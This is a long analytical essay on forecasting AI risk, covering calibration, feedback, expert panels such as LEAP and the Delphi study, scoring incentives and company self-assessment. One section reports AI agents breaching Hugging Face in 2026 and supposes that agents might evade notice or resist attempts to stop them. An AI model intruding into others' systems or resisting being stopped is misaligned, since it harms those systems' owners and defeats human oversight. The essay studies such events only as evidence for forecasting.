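Organisers of AI surveys could easily add half an hour of training, which would probably help panelists who are overconfident about ordinary questions. But learning to say 80% instead of 95% doesn't teach someone whether to say 3% or 0.38%, the XPT medians for extinction from AI. Panelists also answer few questions on which they could get feedback. A LEAP panelist answers about 66 questions a year, so she would need three years to answer as many as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers did in one session, and many of her questions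 won't have resolved by then.

### When one surprise affects every answer

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, give a theoretical reason why fast feedback matters. A forecaster who learns the outcome of each event before forecasting the next can always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, she can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent.

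Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each of ten milestones has a 90% chance of happening by next year if progress is fast, and a 10% chance if it is slow. If she has to forecast all ten today, her honest forecast for each is 50%. But she also knows that either about nine or about one will happen, so she expects to look badly calibrated either way.

If she instead forecasts the milestones one at a time and sees each result before the next forecast, she starts at 50%. She moves to 82% if the first milestone happens, and to 89% if the second does too. She has then learned which kind of world she is in, so her later forecasts will be about right.

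Participants in the XPT had to make all their forecasts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute found that they gave low probabilities to the scores that AI later reached on several benchmarks. A single wrong belief about the speed of progress could explain most of those errors, and monthly surveys like LEAP let people correct such a belief much sooner.

Kadane and Lichtenstein suspected that the overconfidence in earlier experiments was real, but they also thought that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

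### What experience can and can't teach

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied the skill of firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The subject has to contain reliable clues, and the expert needs enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in newborn intensive care units can sometimes detect a dangerous infection before a blood test does, because the infection has early signs and the nurses have seen many sick babies.

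Fast feedback doesn't help much if there are no regular patterns to learn. A stock trader gets quick feedback, but public information offers few clues to how a particular share will do, because the price already reflects that information.

Skill can also be narrow. Kahneman and Klein mention that weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail, and that auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but worse at spotting fraud. An AI researcher could likewise predict test scores well but terrorism poorly.

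Even clear feedback may not reduce a person's confidence. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The training school's results showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure that he understood each candidate.

For long-range forecasts, Kahneman and Klein rely on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005. It had become clear after fifteen years that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history depends on too many accidents. As an example, they ask how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls.

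Another possible explanation is that Tetlock's experts had no training in probability, no reward for accuracy and no prompt feedback. His study can't show how well they would have done with all three. "Impossible" is also too strong for some slow developments, since specialists in the 25-year study described earlier beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. AI risk probably includes both kinds of question. AI test scores have followed trends that people can learn, but a biological attack may depend on one small group's decisions.

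### Feedback on biological misuse

A forecast of misuse combines several judgements, and forecasters get feedback on some of them much sooner than on others. For an AI-assisted biological attack, the chain of judgements might look like this.

| What has to be true | How forecasters could find out | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI can answer difficult laboratory questions | Test scores | Within months |
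| AI helps a novice do the laboratory work | Randomised trials | After a year or so, when newer models are available |
| Someone who wants to cause an epidemic tries | Arrests and intelligence, much of it secret | Irregularly, if ever |
| The attempt succeeds and kills many people | The epidemic itself | Perhaps never |

Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biology study, published in July 2025, got feedback almost at once on their forecasts of when AI would acquire a particular ability. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists only after 2030, but an AI system had already done so in early 2025. This was one of the abilities that the experts had said would raise the risk of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. Their estimate of that increase in risk remains untested.

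A randomised trial by Hong and others (2026), relevant to the second row of the table, tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work and found no significant benefit. This doesn't contradict the test scores, because knowing why an experiment failed is different from having the practical skill to do it. The result also doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and the trial can't show what newer models would do or how much they would help a trained biologist.

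Suppose an expert estimates the risk at 1.5% a year. She sees a 60% chance that AI gives novices real help, which would make the risk 2.3%, and a 40% chance that it doesn't, which would leave the risk at 0.3%. If the trial lowers the first chance to 40%, her estimate falls to 1.1%. In this invented example, she takes the trial seriously and still thinks the risk is several times higher than the earlier 0.3%. An expert who thought only novices mattered, and who found the trial more convincing, could reasonably go back almost to 0.3%.

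Neither result alone is enough to judge experts' views on biological risk. The missed threshold suggests that experts were too slow to expect new abilities, but the trial suggests that abilities may take longer to become dangerous than the test scores imply. Neither result measures how many people want to cause an epidemic.

### Feedback on cybercrime

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) reports losses from cyber-enabled crime every year. They reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. In the ninth LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what the figure would be if AI progress by 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. The last row of the table extrapolates the 2022 to 2025 growth rate of about 27% a year.

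| Reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Recent growth continues | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

For 2026 and 2028, the recent trend lies between the experts' two forecasts. By 2031 it is well above both, so the median expert expects growth to slow even if AI progress is rapid. That could be sensible, since crime can't grow at 27% a year forever. But many panelists wrote that deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages would drive losses up, and those who predicted high losses thought AI helped attackers more than defenders. Experts still gave a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid, so the trend is within the range they considered likely.

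An annual figure lets a panelist notice early that her forecasts are consistently too low. The two scenarios complicate this feedback, though. If losses for 2026 come to $31 billion, the rapid forecast will look right and the slow one too low, but nobody will know until 2030 which scenario came true, and so which forecast to score. There will also be only six annual figures from 2026 to 2031, and a big year for fraud is likely to push up the next year's figure as well.

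A regularly published statistic can also change too rarely to give forecasters much feedback. The same survey asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will classify as authoritarian by 2040. The current figure is two, China and Russia. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that the number will reach four or more, and a 5% chance of five or more. A forecaster could check the index for years, find the figure still at two, and not learn whether 25% was too high.

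### The intrusions of 2026 and other near misses

In the summer of 2026, AI agents breached Hugging Face. Metaculus users had earlier given this kind of intrusion a one-in-four chance of happening before April 2027. If that chance is spread evenly over the 17 months after their forecast, the chance of it happening by the summer of 2026 was about one in eight.

The forecasters foresaw the event but expected it later. An outcome with a one-in-eight chance is not very surprising, and only 16 people had made forecasts. If a rival forecaster had given it a 50% chance, the breach would shift the odds in the rival's favour by a factor of about four. That would be useful evidence about who understands AI agents, provided the breach meets the question's detailed criteria.

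The breach says less about LEAP's major harm event, because it killed nobody and did nothing like $100 billion of damage. It is better described as a near miss, and near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters. A forecaster can split the risk into two parts:

chance of disaster ≈ number of intrusions × chance that an intrusion becomes a disaster.

Each new intrusion is evidence about how often intrusions happen, but much weaker evidence about how often they cause serious harm. If ten intrusions all end without serious harm, the true chance that an intrusion causes serious harm could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% limit. After a hundred harmless intrusions, the limit would be about 3%. These limits hold only if intrusions are independent and the danger stays the same, but more capable agents might be harder to stop.

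Two forecasters can draw opposite lessons from the same near miss. One raises her estimate because AI agents broke into another company's systems, while the other lowers his because people contained them. Organisers could reduce this problem by treating a contained intrusion as a crux and asking panelists in advance how it would change their long-run forecasts. Panelists could also forecast details that bear on containment, such as how long agents remain inside a system before anyone notices and whether they resist attempts to stop them.

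Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environments" for subjects in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His forecasts kept coming true, so he had good reason to trust them.

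Near misses could mislead forecasters. If companies contain every intrusion for five years, forecasters may conclude that intrusions are harmless, when the evidence shows only that containment worked against the agents of that period.

### Outcomes that don't settle the argument

Forecasters can also learn the wrong lesson when a question's criteria leave out something important. For example, LEAP asked experts about government restrictions on the initial release of an AI system, and the median expert gave a 25% chance of one by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. The US directive of June 2026 on two of Anthropic's models didn't count because it came after their release.

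Panelists who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's voluntary holding back of its Mythos model as a sign that AI was already dangerous enough for governments to step in. They also pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that companies' own restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

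Each side could claim that the directive supported its view. The early group was right that a government would soon intervene on a large scale. The late group was right that governments tend to act on use after release, which is why the question remained open. A panelist who gave a high probability for 2026 gets no credit for being nearly right, and will score badly if no release restriction follows. She might conclude that she overestimated governments' concern about AI, when she misjudged only the form of their response.

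The narrow criterion is still defensible. If the institute had counted the directive because it seemed close enough, forecasters could never be sure what they were predicting. It would be better to ask two questions, one about restrictions on initial release and one about any restriction on safety or security grounds. The difference between a panelist's two answers would show how much of her forecast depended on the restriction's legal form.

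### When people act on a warning

In LEAP's ninth survey, some panelists expected warning events to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a forecast of catastrophe can help prevent the outcome that would have tested it. Suppose a forecaster warns of a hundred disasters and correctly gives each a 10% chance of happening if nobody acts. If governments respond every time and reduce the chance to 2%, about two disasters will happen instead of ten, and her forecasts will look five times too high.

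She could try to allow for the response in her forecast. Suppose a government's effort depends on the number she publishes, so that a forecast of 10% leads it to cut the risk by 80%, a forecast of 5% leads to a cut of 40%, and so on. If she publishes q, the chance of disaster becomes

0.1 × (1 − 8q).

The forecaster's published estimate matches the remaining risk only if she publishes about 5.6%, which leads the government to cut the risk by about 44%, from 10% to 5.6%. If she publishes 10% instead, the remaining risk is only 2%, so the accurate forecast leaves people in more danger than the exaggerated one.

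The Brier score gives her the wrong incentive here too. Her expected penalty is 0.052 if she publishes 5.6% and 0.026 if she publishes 10%, because publishing 10% makes the disaster very unlikely and therefore easier to predict. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that her report doesn't affect the event. One anonymous panelist among hundreds has very little influence, so this is mainly a problem for published medians and for well-known forecasters who advise governments.

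Organisers can avoid some of this by asking for two forecasts, one assuming the government acts and one assuming it doesn't, but they can only score the one whose assumption comes true. If the suspension of Anthropic's models prevented an attack, nobody will find out, and forecasters who thought the models were dangerous will look no better than those who thought they were safe. Comparing cases where the government acted with cases where it didn't could even make effective rules look harmful, for the same reason as with mask mandates.

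### Whether LEAP's panelists changed their minds

LEAP can measure how forecasters respond to events by repeating its questions. Its first survey, in the summer of 2025, asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question nine months later, in April and May 2026, and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

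| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Because the rises and falls partly cancel out, the averages understate how much individual answers changed. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century.

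Between the two surveys, AI exceeded some of the panel's benchmark forecasts, so panelists may have learned from their mistakes. The institute doesn't claim that this caused the change, and panelists had also seen new AI models and could read one another's earlier answers. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17, which could be because superforecasters learned from events, moved towards the experts' published view, or both. The institute could check whether the people with the largest forecasting errors changed their answers the most. Even if they did, the question was about AI's importance, and people could raise that estimate without becoming more worried about a disaster.

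Asking a panel the same question every year is another way to test how well it uses evidence, and it doesn't require waiting until 2040. A forecaster who uses evidence well, like Alice in the earlier example, can't predict which way her next revision will go. A single increase doesn't show a problem, but if the average rises year after year, the panel is probably reacting too slowly, and readers could reasonably expect the truth to be higher than its latest forecast.

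The same survey shows how quickly feedback on capabilities can arrive. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert takes. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the AI testing organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above the Mythos figure, so both groups may soon have another result to learn from.

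Forecasts of AI progress are sometimes too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a group that expected somewhat more progress than happened, and says the group as a whole shouldn't change its views much. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make higher benchmark forecasts. But someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect rapid progress on them and still think human-level AI is far off. A correct benchmark forecast would then give her no reason to change her mind.

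### AI forecasters with thousands of results

AI forecasters can get feedback faster than people because their developers can test them on thousands of questions that have already resolved, adjust them and try again the same day. If human experts are poorly calibrated because they lack practice and quick feedback, studying AI forecasters should show how much both help.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi AI's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Seventeen entries also ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard of questions about economic and other statistics. These gains come from more than practice, since Cassi's system divides a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and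 combines the answers of several models.

In *The Copier Line*, a forum user writing as Dominus (2026) examined what the scores on market questions measure. The benchmark gives entrants each question's market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by repeating this price. None scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have scored significantly better than the price if it had been the only entry tested.

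Much of the accuracy of the weaker systems also came from the market price. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9. A system forecasting AI catastrophe by 2100 would have no well-informed market price to start from.

Tests on past questions are less reliable than they look, because a system may find the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes one system with a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Later information had leaked into 1.65% of its search results. A test on still-open questions covered only 64 markets, too few to show whether the system's performance differed from the market's.

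In another case, an AI system beat a human crowd only after researchers adjusted its probabilities with a formula that they didn't apply to the crowd's. This kind of adjustment corrects for general overconfidence or underconfidence, much as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers learned to do in one session. It would be fairer to correct the crowd's probabilities in the same way.

AI systems could, in principle, practise long-range forecasting on past questions, whereas human experts have to wait years to see how their forecasts turn out. A developer could train a model only on text written before 2010 and ask it about 2025. Good forecasts would be evidence of skill at forecasting fifteen years ahead. The model would have less text to learn from than current systems, and the developer would have to exclude all later text misdated to before 2010. The model could practise on questions about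 wars, epidemics and new technologies, but there would still be no AI catastrophes to practise on.

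## Whether pay, reputation and community move the estimates

Even a forecaster who has learned from feedback may have reasons to report a number she doesn't believe. An expert who privately puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% might say 10% among colleagues who admire concern about AI, or 0.5% among colleagues who find it embarrassing. Both pressures are plausible, but there is little evidence of their size.

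### Reasons to give a high number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk are probably inflated, partly because of who chooses the field. They say many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which also gives them some reason to fear that the change will be terrible. They also think forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. They don't measure either effect.

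People with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely as others to accept an invitation to the LEAP forecasting panel, but correcting for this barely changed the main results. Few of the XPT's superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, which doesn't fit well with the idea that forecasters mostly come from that community.

Selection could matter more in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts through the two recruitment channels they could track, and 163 completed the survey. Other people could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may be more worried than experts in general, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

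The specialists who rated the severity of overreliance on AI don't seem to have exaggerated their own subject, which counts against the second concern. Their ratings placed it twentieth, whereas it came eighth when all 272 experts chose their top three worries from the full list. The two rankings come from different questions, so the comparison is only rough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that a high "p(doom)", a person's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. This would explain high public estimates better than high estimates in an anonymous survey. The University of Queensland press release *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) similarly states that anonymous answers reported in aggregate limit the influence of individual interests.

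An expert who wants governments to act still has a reason to try to raise the published average, even when answers are anonymous. If 120 people rate a risk and one of them says 100% instead of 5%, the mean rises by 0.8 percentage points. The median would hardly change, but the Delphi study reports means.

High estimates also attract attention. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, which reports on the Delphi study, opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The definition of catastrophe, which Axios gives further down, also includes $100 billion in financial losses with no deaths. Neil Thompson, one of the study's authors, called the findings "a call to arms" in the university's press release. This is evidence about which findings people publicise, but it doesn't show that any panelist raised an estimate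 to get publicity, and an anonymous panelist would have gained little by doing so.

The argument that funding affects the estimates is also mostly conjecture. A researcher whose grants depend on AI risk has a reason to want the risk to look large. Showing that this affects her estimates would require comparing them with those of similar researchers who don't depend on such grants. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design. It isn't obvious which results the bank would have preferred, and Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

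### Reasons to give a low number

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk. They find the reasons for this less persuasive and leave them out because of where they place the burden of proof, but the burden of proof doesn't affect which pressures are stronger.

An employee with $2 million of shares in an AI company, for example, could lose a lot if public alarm leads to strict regulation. She may find reassuring arguments more convincing than she otherwise would, even if she doesn't lie about the risk. This is conjecture too, and it can't have lowered the Delphi study's averages much, because only nine of the 227 experts whose type of employer the study reports worked at leading AI companies. If all nine had said 0% and everyone else had averaged 10%, the overall average would have been 9.6%.

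LEAP invited more people from leading AI companies, but they were less than half as likely as others to accept. Those who declined may know things about unreleased systems that would raise or lower the panel's estimates, so their absence could matter more than any bias in the answers of those who joined.

Experts may also fear seeming alarmist. An economist whose colleagues regard human extinction as science fiction takes a professional risk by giving it a 10% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same pressure among AI safety researchers, except that there it favors high estimates.

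People who care about their forecasting record have a further reason to give low estimates. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1% a year. There is about a 95% chance that no disaster happens in five years, and in that case a colleague who says 0% will look right every year. A proper scoring rule would favour the 1% forecast in the long run, but people who remember only whether the disaster happened will be more impressed by the colleague.

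The superforecasters' low estimates in the XPT are equally consistent with this pressure and with honest doubt. LEAP's superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 more likely than its experts did, so a general reluctance to predict harm from AI doesn't explain superforecasters' low extinction estimates.

### How reputation causes both herding and exaggeration

Economists have studied similar pressures on professional forecasters of growth or company profits. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that forecasters can move towards the consensus when they want a good reputation, and away from it when they want to be the best.

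In their model, everyone shares a public estimate μ, and each forecaster also has private evidence that points to a value s. Her honest forecast is a weighted average of the two,

h = (τs + νμ) / (τ + ν),

where τ is the precision of her own evidence and ν is the precision of the public estimate. Suppose she is predicting next year's growth in cybercrime losses. The public estimate is 20%, her own evidence points to 40%, and both are equally precise, so her honest forecast is 30%.

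If her audience assumes she is honest, they can work backwards from a forecast of 30% and conclude that her evidence pointed to 40%. But she expects the true figure to be about 30%, so her evidence will probably look 10 points too high when that figure is published. She would seem better informed if the audience thought her evidence had pointed to 30%, so she reports 25%, halfway between the public estimate and 30%.

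This trick can't work for long, because the audience will learn to expect it. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that once the audience expects it, forecasts are no longer biased towards the public estimate, but they contain less information. In one equilibrium, the forecaster can credibly say whether her evidence is above or below the public estimate, but not by how much.

Her incentives change if the closest forecaster wins a prize, shared with anyone equally close. Her best chance of being right is still 30%, but when the outcome is far from the public estimate, fewer rivals will have predicted it, so she would share the prize with fewer people. She therefore gives her own evidence more weight than it deserves. With very many forecasters and equally precise evidence, the equilibrium weight is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, instead of a half.

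| What she wants | What she reports |
|---|---|
| To be as accurate as possible | 30% |
| To look well informed to people who assume she is honest | 25% |
| To win a prize for the closest forecast | 32.4% |

Most forecasters probably have both motives. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combine the two and find that forecasts are honest only if the motives balance exactly. The evidence that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite from professional forecasters suggests that they exaggerate. High forecasts tended to be too high and low forecasts too low, as one would expect if forecasters put too much weight on their own evidence.

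*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, supports part of the theory of reputation. Participants who wanted evaluators to think them well informed were more likely to tell the truth when the outcome was more uncertain and when the evaluators expected honesty, as the theory predicts. Some of their other behaviour didn't fit the standard theory.

This is harder to apply to AI risk because experts don't share a consensus. If a safety researcher's colleagues mostly say 20% and an economist's colleagues mostly say 0.5%, herding will raise the researcher's estimate and lower the economist's. A forecaster who wants to stand out will instead move away from her group's view. So even if reputation affects every forecast, it could push the average in either direction.

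The model also assumes that the audience will judge the forecaster by the outcome. Nobody can do that yet for a forecast about 2100, so people may judge her by her professional standing instead. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, give a reason to doubt that standing is a good guide to accuracy. They asked 208 academics to predict how well 15 ways of motivating online workers had performed in an experiment. Academics with higher rank or more citations did not make better forecasts, and full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. The academics had expected highly cited colleagues to do better.

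### Whether paying for accuracy helps

Rewards for accuracy could counteract some of these pressures. The June 2021 experiment described earlier is good evidence that prizes can help ordinary people forecast questions that resolve within weeks.

It is less clear that money would help experts. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, online workers who spent longer on their forecasts made smaller errors, but there was much less evidence of this among academics and students. The study didn't assign the time at random, so careful people may simply have taken longer. Still, if payment works mainly by making people try harder, it may improve novices' forecasts more than those of experts who already take the questions seriously.

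Complicated payments can also make forecasts worse, as the daily peer payments in the 2018 experiment seem to have done on some easy questions.

Even a proper scoring rule can mislead someone who studies the possible payments too closely. Suppose an organiser pays $10 minus $10 times the Brier score, and a participant believes an event has a 2% chance of happening.

| She reports | Payment if it doesn't happen | Payment if it happens | Expected payment |
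|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10.00 | $0.40 | $9.80 |
| 20% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $9.48 |

If a forecaster believes the probability is 2%, reporting 20% costs her 32 cents on average but avoids the worst payment. A cautious person might choose that as insurance, and the organiser would then record a probability ten times her real one. In forecasts of AI catastrophe, a distortion of this size would be larger than many of the disagreements researchers are trying to measure. It may be better to tell participants that honest answers earn the most on average, and to give the formula only to those who ask.

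### Comparing the Delphi study with LEAP

The Delphi study and LEAP seem to give very different estimates for the next few years. The experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies take no additional precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI with dangerous capabilities. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even if AI progress is rapid.

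LEAP also asked about a smaller harm event. The median forecasts were a 62% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying them gives about a 16% chance that it happens by 2031. This figure is rough because the medians come from separate questions and may reflect different experts.

| | Delphi study | LEAP, catastrophe | LEAP, smaller event |
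|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or harm such as global democratic collapse | Deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage |
| Assumption | No additional precautions | Rapid AI progress | None |
| Forecast | Up to 21.5% per risk by late 2030 | 1% by 2030 | About 16% by 2031 |
| How the answers were combined | Mean | Median | Product of two medians |

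The definitions probably account for most of the difference. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. With the same panel, pay and recruitment, changing the definition of the event raises the LEAP experts' estimate from 1% to about 16%, most of the way to 21.5%.

But this comparison makes the two studies look closer than they are. LEAP's 16% includes accidents that kill a few hundred people and do little damage, which the Delphi study wouldn't count as catastrophes. It also covers every kind of AI-driven event, while the Delphi study's 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and the experts didn't estimate them jointly. Even so, the chance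 that at least one of the 24 risks causes a catastrophe must be at least as high as the chance for the risk most likely to cause one.

Other features of the definition make the Delphi threshold easier to reach. A total surveillance state counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. The study also asked about harm over five years, so an expert could reasonably add up many small losses, whereas LEAP asked about a single event. Even with slow AI progress, LEAP's median forecasts for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI total roughly $170 billion for 2026 to 2030, if losses rise steadily between the years it asked about. If AI plays a part in three-fifths of that, fraud in one country would count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing because some risks cause more damage than that every year.

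It is also unclear how much of the harm experts would have expected without AI. A commenter on the forum post *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* asks whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk. If they wouldn't, people may be associating AI with existing dangers. LEAP has partly tested this. Assuming rapid progress, its median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming part of almost every path to disaster. Two experts who expect the same future could therefore give different estimates of AI risk because they disagree about which harms count as caused by AI.

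The estimates also depend on the scenario. When experts in the Delphi study assumed that governments and companies take sensible and affordable precautions, their estimates fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 7% for reckless competition between developers. LEAP's panelists could decide how governments would respond. But assuming precautions doesn't remove the gap, because the Delphi estimates for all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

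The Delphi study's answer format may have raised the figures further. Respondents divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so someone with no idea what to expect might give each level 20, which would put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. LEAP's panelists had no such starting point. Nobody has tested how much this affected the answers, but the highest estimates are close to the 20% that an even split would produce.

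Using the mean instead of the median also changes a group's estimate. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The mean is usually higher than the median when most answers are low, but it isn't always higher. On the Metaculus question about a harmful AI malfunction before 2032, the mean was 64%, below the median of 75%.

Non-response can't easily explain the whole gap. If the experts who responded to Saeri and colleagues' invitations averaged 21.5% on the most dangerous risk, and everyone who didn't respond would have said 1%, the average for all 826 invitees would still be about 5%. This calculation doesn't account for people who nominated themselves or for any bias in the original list of invitations.

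Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, within an order of magnitude. That is a very loose test for an estimate of 10%, because an order of magnitude either way covers 1% to 100%.

### An experiment on incentives

After these adjustments, the Delphi study's estimates still look somewhat higher than LEAP's. LEAP pays its experts and offers prizes for accuracy, while the Delphi study mentions no payment, but the studies also differ in their experts, questions, scenarios, formats and averages. Nobody can measure the effects of these differences precisely enough to tell whether pay explains the remaining gap. Experts also chose which study to join. If those who care about prizes tend to have lower estimates to begin with, LEAP's estimates would be lower even if the prizes changed nobody's answer.

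Random assignment would solve this problem. An organiser could build on an idea that Marinovic and colleagues discuss, which is to detect strategic answers by comparing anonymous surveys of forecasters with surveys that publish their names.

1. Invite AI experts from a single list, and randomly vary the fee and whether the invitation mentions risk. Comparing who joins, and what they say, would measure selection.
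2. Ask everyone for their estimates anonymously and for a flat fee. Use several definitions of catastrophe, and randomly give people either one box for a probability or five levels of harm.
3. Randomly offer half of them prizes for accuracy on questions that will resolve within a year. Separately, tell a random half that their names will appear next to their next set of forecasts.
4. Ask everyone the same questions again, along with the short-run questions.

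The prizes couldn't depend on the long-run answers, since nobody will know the outcome in time to award them. The experiment would test whether rewarding accuracy on short-run questions also changes people's long-run estimates. The short-run results would show whether the prizes also made people more accurate.

Publishing forecasters' names would test whether reputation affects their estimates. If safety researchers' estimates rise and economists' fall, each towards the usual view in their own field, the forecasters are probably herding. If they move away from their colleagues' views, they are probably trying to stand out. The average for the whole panel could stay the same in either case, so the organiser would need to analyse each group separately.

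The experiment would need many experts because their estimates vary so much. In the XPT, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 spanned a 48-fold range. At that spread, an organiser would need about 270 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an incentive that doubles the typical estimate. If LEAP split its 339 experts into two groups, it could reliably detect only changes by a factor of about 2.4 or more.

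Asking everyone twice helps because the organiser can compare each person's two answers. If first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, LEAP would have enough experts to detect a change by a factor of about 1.7. The organiser would also have to decide in advance how to treat answers of 0%, which have no logarithm, and keep track of people who leave after learning that their names will be public.

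### When companies judge their own models

AI companies also judge the risks of their own models, for instance when they test a new system for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release it. Unlike a survey respondent, a company can lose a great deal of money by concluding that a model is too dangerous. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem. A developer that holds back a model bears the financial loss itself, while everyone shares the benefits of safety.

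Suppose a company would earn $5 billion from releasing a model. A disaster would cause $100 billion of damage, but the company could lose at most the $20 billion it is worth. If it cares only about profit, it will release the model if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 25%. If the benefit to the public is also $5 billion, the public would want the model released only if the chance is below 5%. A company that honestly estimates the risk at 10% would therefore release the model against the public's interest. If it also wants to avoid criticism, it has a reason to say that the risk is below 5%.

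Companies can also gain from calling their models dangerous, since a model that could cause a disaster must be very capable. When Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, it may have been acting out of caution, but the decision also drew attention to what the model could do. One decision isn't enough to tell which motive mattered more. The decision influenced outside forecasters, including the LEAP panelists who expected early government restrictions. If companies exaggerate or play down such dangers, the error can spread to independent experts.

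A small bias can matter more in a company's decision than in a survey. If every member of a survey panel lowers their estimate from 11% to 9%, few readers will notice. But if a company has promised to withhold any model with a risk above 10%, the same change allows it to release the model. The company may also choose which tests to run and when to stop testing, and it often publishes only a verdict such as "safe enough", which can't be given a Brier score because it doesn't state a probability.

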